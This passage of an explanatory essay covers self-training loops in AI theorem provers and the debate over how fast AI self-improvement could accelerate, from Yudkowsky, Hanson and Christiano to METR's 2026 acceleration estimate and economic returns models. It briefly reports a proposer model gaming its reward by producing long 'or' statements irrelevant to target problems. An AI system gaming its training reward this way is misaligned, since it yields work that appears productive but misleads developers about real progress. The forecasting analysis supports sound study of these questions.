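Bailey and colleagues also tried keeping the proposer fixed instead of training it, which they say is how AlphaProof works. This beat the baseline but did worse than training a proposer that was shown the unsolved problems, with or without the guide, because the solver soon mastered the kinds of problem the fixed proposer wrote.

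The solver can also stop the loop. When it was trained with a popular method called CISPO, its answers quickly lost variety, so it solved each problem either every time or never. The proposer gets no reward in either case, so it stopped learning, and the system ended up with the same fitted ceiling as CISPO alone.

The loop was only partly "self-guided", because the guide's standards came partly from people. During a long trial run, the researchers read the generated problems, identified their flaws and changed the guide's instructions to mark such problems down. The guide also stayed fixed throughout, and Bailey and colleagues expect that it would have to learn too before the method could reach the hardest problems.

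### Predicting when further rounds will stop helping

Wang and colleagues' measure of how much is new in each round, which they call *learnable information gain*, also works as a stopping rule. If the cost of a text is how badly a small model trained on the previous round predicts it, averaged over the tokens, then

gain = average cost of the new round's text − average cost of the previous round's text

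If the loss is 2.0 on the previous round's text and 2.3 on the new round's, the gain is 0.3. Training stops when the gain stays below a tenth of its first value for two rounds in a row.

In all six methods tracked for 15 rounds, the gain fell below that threshold one to four rounds before accuracy peaked. Stopping by this rule would have raised the average final accuracy from 39.0% to 46.3%, less than a percentage point below the best possible with a stopping point chosen in hindsight. The rule needs no answer key, which a developer may not have.

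The measure detects novelty, and novelty isn't always useful. If the small model fits the previous round perfectly, the gain equals

KL(new ‖ previous) + H(new) − H(previous)

where KL measures how far the two rounds' texts differ and H measures how varied each one is. A round can therefore differ from the last and still score zero, if it has lost enough variety. A proposer that writes a fresh kind of nonsense in every round could score well for a long time, so this rule might not have caught the long "or" statements while they were still changing.

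After the model stopped improving, Wang and colleagues added outside problems similar to those it was getting wrong. Its maths average rose another 2.1 points, so the model could still learn, but training on its own problems no longer helped.

### Teacher and student

In 1998, Pollack and Blair warned that the teacher and student in self-play could settle into a mediocre stable state that works for both but in which learning stops. The CISPO run came close to this, because the solver stopped varying its answers and the proposer had nothing left to respond to. Acikgoz and colleagues similarly suggest that their small models peaked early because the two roles had reached something like an equilibrium.

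The long "or" statements are a different kind of failure because the proposer and solver never settled. The proposer kept finding new ways to earn its reward and the solver kept earning its own by proving the resulting statements, but their work became less and less relevant to the target problems. A backgammon program always trains on games of backgammon, but a proposer can change what the solver practises. The theory of self-play offers little help here because, according to *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (2026), most of it covers opponents, while a proposer and a prover are supposed to cooperate.

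Researchers have overcome two of these plateaus. Expert iteration stalled because nearly all its attempts failed, and STP got past that point by adding conjectures the solver could prove. Models that had proposed useless problems began to propose useful ones mainly when Bailey and colleagues had them work from a list of unsolved problems. Performance still peaks early when models train on answers they label themselves, usually within about four rounds, and using larger models has only delayed the peak. None of the long runs used a model with more than 8 billion parameters, so it is unclear how long a leading model could keep learning from problems it sets itself.

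## What the record has been used to say about takeoff speed

A model that writes good practice problems for itself is doing a small part of an AI researcher's job. If AI could do the whole job, each model could help build a better one, which would be better at building the next. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good called the expected result an "intelligence explosion". *Takeoff speed* is how quickly AI would go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Until recently nobody had measured AI speeding up AI research, so people argued from games. Those who expected a fast takeoff tended to cite Go, and those who expected a slow one cited chess.

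### What changes when the task is research

In self-play, the rules determine each result immediately and with almost no computation, so each of AlphaGo Zero's millions of games was scored correctly. A researcher who thinks of a better way to train language models has to train one and test it, which can take weeks. Small trials are faster but can mislead, as Khatri and colleagues found with batch sizes.

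Experiments also use computing power, which a company has to buy or build. A thousand AI researchers sharing one processor would spend most of their time waiting for it.

A Hex program on a small board stops improving once it plays perfectly, whereas AI research has no known end. There must be some limit to what the best possible software could do with a given computer, but nobody knows how far away it is.

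Research also differs from self-play because it can change the method of learning, which stays fixed in a self-play program. When the programs in earlier sections got past a plateau, it was usually because people had changed the method. Stockfish's developers replaced a hand-written formula with a network, KataGo's developers replaced one kind of network with another, and Bailey and colleagues rewrote their guide's instructions. AI research consists of making changes like these. A plateau in one method is therefore weak evidence about a system that can invent the next method, though how well AI can do that is still an open question.

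### The exchange over AlphaGo Zero

In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, debated the economist Robin Hanson on whether a single AI system could "foom", or improve so fast that it overtook the rest of the world. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a summary of this debate and a later one, Hanson expected the change to be gradual and take decades, like the Industrial Revolution, while Yudkowsky expected it to take between a few hours and a few years.

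Hanson accepted that feedback loops exist. In *Fund UberTool?*, a post from the debate, he described groups of tools that help improve one another, sometimes very quickly. He wrote that such "storms of mutual improvement" usually run out soon, and that no more than three in history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

After DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero in October 2017, Yudkowsky argued in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* that it was evidence for his side of the debate over takeoff speed. In about two years, Go programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to being far stronger than any human. He had thought a jump like this might need an AI redesigning itself, but DeepMind had only improved and simplified a program. He admitted he would have lost money betting against such fast progress.

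Yudkowsky also stressed how simple AlphaGo Zero was. Hanson had expected accumulated knowledge and many specialised components to matter more than a system's overall design, so that no one laboratory could get far ahead of the others. AlphaGo Zero used one network where its predecessor had two, and none of the Go knowledge humans had built up over centuries, yet it was stronger. Yudkowsky conceded that Go is a closed system that suits self-play, but pointed out that humans had still needed centuries to learn it.

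Hanson replied that computing had for decades produced simple, general tools with superhuman results, such as those for sorting a list or fitting a statistical trend. None of them had brought AI close to human breadth, and he saw no reason to think that AlphaGo Zero was the last tool needed. He added that useful software usually combines many tools, and that most of the work goes into managing the combination. He thought takeoff depended on how fast one system could improve across as wide a range of tasks as the whole economy, and that human-level AI could take centuries at past rates of progress. He said better evidence would come from seeing how complex the broadest AI systems turned out to be.

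Language models have since provided some of that evidence, and it mostly favours Yudkowsky on design. One kind of network, the transformer, can now learn to write code, prove theorems or play Go. The estimate of "centuries" also looks much too long. But Lambert (2026) writes in *Lossy self-improvement* that building a leading model is "incredibly complex, and only becoming more-so", which is close to what Hanson said about software in general.

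Hanson also predicted that no one laboratory would leave the rest behind, and so far he has been right. Lambert counts two or perhaps three laboratories with access to the best models. Even in Go, other developers, such as KataGo's, caught up quickly.

### Was progress in chess smooth?

By 2021 Yudkowsky's main opponent was Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. Christiano expected the world economy to double over four years before it ever doubled in one year, so people would see obviously abnormal growth well before the fastest phase. He reasoned that when someone can build a remarkable machine, someone could usually have built a slightly worse one a little earlier, so AI that is mediocre at improving AI should come before AI that is great at it. He still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

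In September 2021 Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky discussed takeoff speed in a written conversation, later published as a transcript. Christiano asked Yudkowsky to predict the shape of a graph of chess engines' strength over time. Yudkowsky guessed that it would rise a little faster around Deep Blue, level off, then jump with AlphaZero, but said he had no strong opinion.

The Stockfish ratings show a jump of that kind in 2020, when the engine adopted a neural network. The gain was about as large as the previous three years of progress. It is a clear break from one release to the next, but looks fairly small on a graph covering several decades.

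The jump in Go was much larger. Christiano estimated that Go programs had been gaining about 200 Elo points a year, and that AlphaZero was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. At that rate the gain would have taken 16 years, so he first put AlphaZero 11 years ahead of schedule. He then subtracted at least two years for the extra computing power used during play, and some more because self-play tends to exaggerate ratings. His final estimate was about ten years, twice what he had said earlier in the conversation.

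Christiano thought that Go programs had improved suddenly because so few people had been working on them. Chess engines had many developers, who found most improvements as soon as they became possible. As a technology becomes more valuable, more people work on it and large surprises become rarer. AI research now attracts enormous investment, so by this argument it should improve steadily, as chess engines did. He conceded that if AI improving AI turned out to be like AlphaZero, "it would happen extremely fast".

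Yudkowsky argued that a smooth graph drawn afterwards proves little, because someone looking back can usually find a scale on which progress was smooth. Christiano answered that his graph for Go dated from 2014, before AlphaGo. Yudkowsky also argued that smooth improvement can have sudden effects. A self-driving car that handles 99% of road situations has almost no economic value, but one that also handles the last 1% could replace human drivers. Similarly, an AI that does research might be of little use on its own until it can do every part of the job.

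This is his best reply, because it allows AI's measured ability to improve smoothly while its contribution to research suddenly jumps. But Christiano can answer that AI doesn't have to do the whole job to be useful, since people can do the parts it can't.

### Loops that slow down

François Chollet, a software engineer known for his work on machine learning, made a more general case for slow progress in a 2017 essay, *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. He pointed out that science is already a self-improving system, because it produces instruments, computers and mathematical methods that help scientists make further discoveries. Yet the number of scientists has grown exponentially while progress, in his judgement, has been roughly linear. The easiest discoveries come first, and as a field grows, its members spend more time learning what is known and keeping up with one another.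 He expected similar obstacles to slow any AI that tried to improve itself.

*The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* uses smartphones to make a related argument. Their sales and abilities grew explosively together from 2010 to about 2015, until most people who wanted one had one. Something eventually limits every feedback loop, and for AI that might be computing hardware.

The difficulty with Chollet's comparison is that a scientific discovery doesn't produce more scientists, whom societies take decades to raise and train. If a discovery halved the cost of running AI researchers, a company could immediately run twice as many. As for smartphones, every loop has a limit, but we can't infer from this whether AI would reach its limit slightly or enormously above human ability.

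A blog post from Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, expressed the comparison with chess as a formula. Doubling an engine's computing power adds a roughly constant number of Elo points, so strength grows with the logarithm of computing power. If the same is true of designing machines, so that a machine's rate of improvement is proportional to the logarithm of its intelligence, then its intelligence after time T would grow like T × log T, barely faster than a straight line. The post argues that this assumption is plausible enough to cast doubt on Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, without claiming to know that it is true.

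But the result depends heavily on the scale. Elo is logarithmic, and in Jones's Hex experiments the underlying strength grew about eighteenfold with every tenfold increase in compute. If research ability behaved like that underlying strength, the rate of improvement would be proportional to intelligence raised to the power of about 1.25, and the same reasoning would imply an explosion. Nobody knows which scale research ability follows, if either, so learning curves from games can't settle how fast takeoff would be.

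### The returns model

A standard model in the economics of research describes how much progress a given amount of effort buys. Let A be the level of AI software, such as how much a model can do with a fixed amount of computing power, and let R be the research effort. Then

A′/A = c × R^L × A^(−B)

Here A′/A is the growth rate of software and c is a constant. L measures how much extra effort speeds up progress, while B measures how much harder progress becomes as researchers use up the easier ideas. Once AI supplies the research effort, R grows in proportion to A, and the formula becomes

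A′/A = c × A^(L − B)

Each time A doubles, its growth rate changes by a factor of 2^(L − B), so the growth rate rises if r, defined as L/B, is above 1 and falls if r is below 1. With B = 1 and r = 0.83, each doubling takes 2^0.17 times as long as the last, or about 12% longer. With r = 1.2, each takes about 13% less time. The table shows both cases, assuming the first doubling takes six months.

| r | 1st doubling | 5th doubling | 10th doubling | All ten |
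|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | 6 months | 9.6 months | 17.3 months | 108 months |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 60 months |
| 1.2 | 6 months | 3.4 months | 1.7 months | 35 months |

Ten doublings make the software about 1,000 times better. With r = 0.83 this takes nine years. In this model, an r below 1 means diminishing returns, so growth keeps slowing but never stops, although people sometimes treat it as proof that self-improvement would eventually end.

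Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that a self-improving AI would either stall or explode, because anything in between would need exactly the right law of diminishing returns. Steady exponential growth does require r to be exactly 1. But the top row of the table also shows an outcome between stalling and exploding, and many other values of r would give a similar result.

In the model with r = 1.2, infinitely many further doublings occur within a year of the tenth. That can't happen, because going around the loop takes time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that growth can become infinite at a finite date only if this *generation time* rapidly approaches zero. In the bottom row, each doubling from the seventh onwards takes less than three months. If training and testing a new AI model takes at least that long, AI models could keep to that schedule only by improving more with each generation.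 Growth could still be faster than exponential, but it would stay finite.

### Estimating r

Researchers usually estimate r from the period when humans did the research. If software improves at a steady rate, then L times the growth rate of research effort must equal B times the growth rate of software. It follows that

r = growth rate of software / growth rate of research effort

For example, if software doubles every 12 months and the number of researchers doubles every 18 months, r is 1.5.

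The research organisation Epoch AI applied this kind of model to several areas of software in 2024. For chess software, its central estimate was about 0.83, a little below the threshold. Its estimates for some other areas were above 1, and the uncertainty was large. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, combined evidence from several fields and found that AI software had probably been improving faster than research effort was growing. In their model, that makes the feedback loop strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

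These estimates share the weakness of measuring all research effort by the number of researchers, when laboratories were also buying far more computing power for experiments. If computing power grew as fast as the workforce and contributed as much to progress, an estimate of 1.2 based on researchers alone would be twice their real effect. The relevant r would then be 0.6 if AI multiplied the researchers but not the computers.

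This is probably the best argument against a software-only explosion. The best reply is that better software also lets a laboratory do more with the computing power it already has. If a new method trains an equally good model with half the computation, the laboratory can run twice as many experiments of that size. More able researchers might also waste fewer experiments. The laboratory would still need some experiments at full scale, because results from small runs may not hold there.

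### The case for diminishing returns in 2026

By 2026 AI was doing enough research for people to argue about the self-improvement loop. Lambert, who works on training language models, wrote in March that AI would become central to developing AI but wouldn't cause explosive progress. He argued that an explosion would require models to keep improving themselves, each improvement to make the next one larger, and friction to stay low. He expected progress to look more linear than exponential in hindsight.

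One of his reasons is that agents are good at improving a single number, such as a model's score on one test, while the best researchers make many ideas work together. He estimates that over 90% of the challenge in the later stages of training is gaining the last 1–3% of performance, especially without harming the model's other abilities. He also expects more repetition as developers add more agents. Such repetition would fit the narrow range of queries that Yu and colleagues got from GPT-5.5.

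In September, Naam (2026) estimated in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. If his measure of strength corresponds to r, he puts r at only 0.1 to 0.2 and disagrees substantially with Eth and Davidson. He also argued that keeping up the present pace takes exponentially more resources, and that there were no signs of acceleration. He still expected very rapid progress by the standards of other technologies, and warned that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI.

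### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Evidence of acceleration appeared less than six weeks later. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic examining internal data and interviewing about 15 staff. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports the main result, that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025. The 95% confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8.

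Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4 (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

Outsiders can't check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

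The internal data may explain why Naam saw no acceleration. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that someone looking only at released models could still argue that progress jumped once and otherwise kept its old pace. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement.) The unreleased models make that hard to believe. People who expected AI to speed up research had also guessed too low. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

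Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger change in the work of researchers. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. The argument goes like this, with illustrative figures in the first step:

1. Progress comes from more training compute and from better methods. Suppose compute normally provides 40% of it and methods 60%. To double the total without extra compute, methods have to provide 160%, or about 2.7 times as much as before.
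2. Better methods come from researchers' work and from experiments. If the two matter equally, the pace is proportional to √(labour × experiment compute). With no extra compute for experiments, labour has to increase by 2.7², or about sevenfold.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour. Cotra's rough estimate is tenfold.

Anthropic's staff informally estimate a speedup of about twelvefold, which is close, though people often misjudge their own productivity. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports a less useful figure, eight times as much code per engineer per day in the second quarter of 2026, which the company says almost certainly overstates the real gain.

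Both sides can use Cotra's calculation. To a sceptic, getting twice the progress from ten times the labour shows diminishing returns, and the labour has to keep growing to maintain that pace. Cotra replies that it probably will, because each new model makes researchers even faster. If the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

### Other causes, and tasks without a check

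Progress has sped up before without AI doing much of the research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that growth in the best score on its index became 90% faster in April 2024, around the time companies were turning to reinforcement learning and reasoning models. That speedup was about as large as the one METR measured, and it seems to have come from a new method. METR's comparison period began just before the 2024 speedup, so the later acceleration came on top of it. METR thinks that causes other than AI assistance probably contributed in late 2025.

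The earlier acceleration didn't appear in one of the four measures in Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* That measure was based on a test that gives models no tools and only five attempts to submit working code. Epoch AI suggests that reinforcement learning hadn't focused on working under such tight limits. A new training method can therefore speed up progress on the tasks it suits and have little effect on others.

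Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, similarly objects that much of the evidence for METR's result comes from tasks that a program can mark right or wrong. He describes a study in which AI agents tackled research questions from unpublished papers, and the people who wrote the papers graded the results. The agents could build the software for an experiment, but they did badly at deciding what evidence would answer the question, using feedback, and recognising that an approach had failed and they should start again.

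The record of self-training would lead us to expect this, because those parts of research have no quick external check. AI could still speed up research, since people can make those decisions while AI does the rest, but human judgement could become the bottleneck. On the other hand, progress on many questions in AI research can be measured with a number, such as how well a model predicts new text, and agents can learn to improve that number even if they are poor judges of what is interesting.

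### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

OpenAI published its own measurements of loss in November 2026. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, and lower is better. OpenAI measured 13 models on internal code that it had kept out of their training. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that companies should share their models' loss as a basis for common safety standards.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then by about 0.156 a year, or seven times as fast. The paper notes that standard scaling laws, which predict loss from the resources used in training, would have suggested a slowdown.

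Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that perplexity differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Base models had nearly plateaued on this measure before progress resumed. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, took the record as confirmation that pre-training still had room to improve. During the flat stretch, overall progress on Epoch AI's index nearly doubled in speed, because reinforcement learning was improving the finished models while the base models hardly changed. Someone who tracked only perplexity would have missed most of the progress from 2023 to 2025.

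If the measurement is sound, the sudden change fits poorly with Christiano's view that heavily funded fields have few surprises. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects an artefact. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens, which affects the score if nobody corrects for it, and the company says the test text was limited. Mowshowitz doubts this explains the shape of the curve. The later, steeper part of the curve also rests on only a few models. Even if the curve is accurate, it can't show whether AI researchers, human researchers or larger training runs caused the change.

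Lambert instead replies that a lower loss doesn't guarantee a more useful model. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, agrees in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning, though he calls loss an excellent research tool. He published Anthropic's curve in response to OpenAI's.

Kaplan also says that most of the recent growth in capabilities came from better algorithms rather than more computing power. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, less than outsiders usually estimated. This supports the idea that software can improve quickly without ever-larger training runs. But Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers need it to find better algorithms, so his account of recent growth doesn't show that AI could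 keep finding them with a fixed number of processors.

A year of faster progress doesn't settle whether r is above 1. When AI takes over work that people used to do, research effort rises sharply, and in the returns model progress then speeds up whatever the value of r. Anthropic and OpenAI are still in the middle of that change. Once AI does nearly all the work, little human labour will be left to replace, and further speedups will have to come from better AI. If companies then hold their computing power fixed and each doubling takes less time than the last, r is above 1. If doublings start to take longer, Naam and Lambert were right about diminishing returns, though AI could still improve a thousandfold within a decade.
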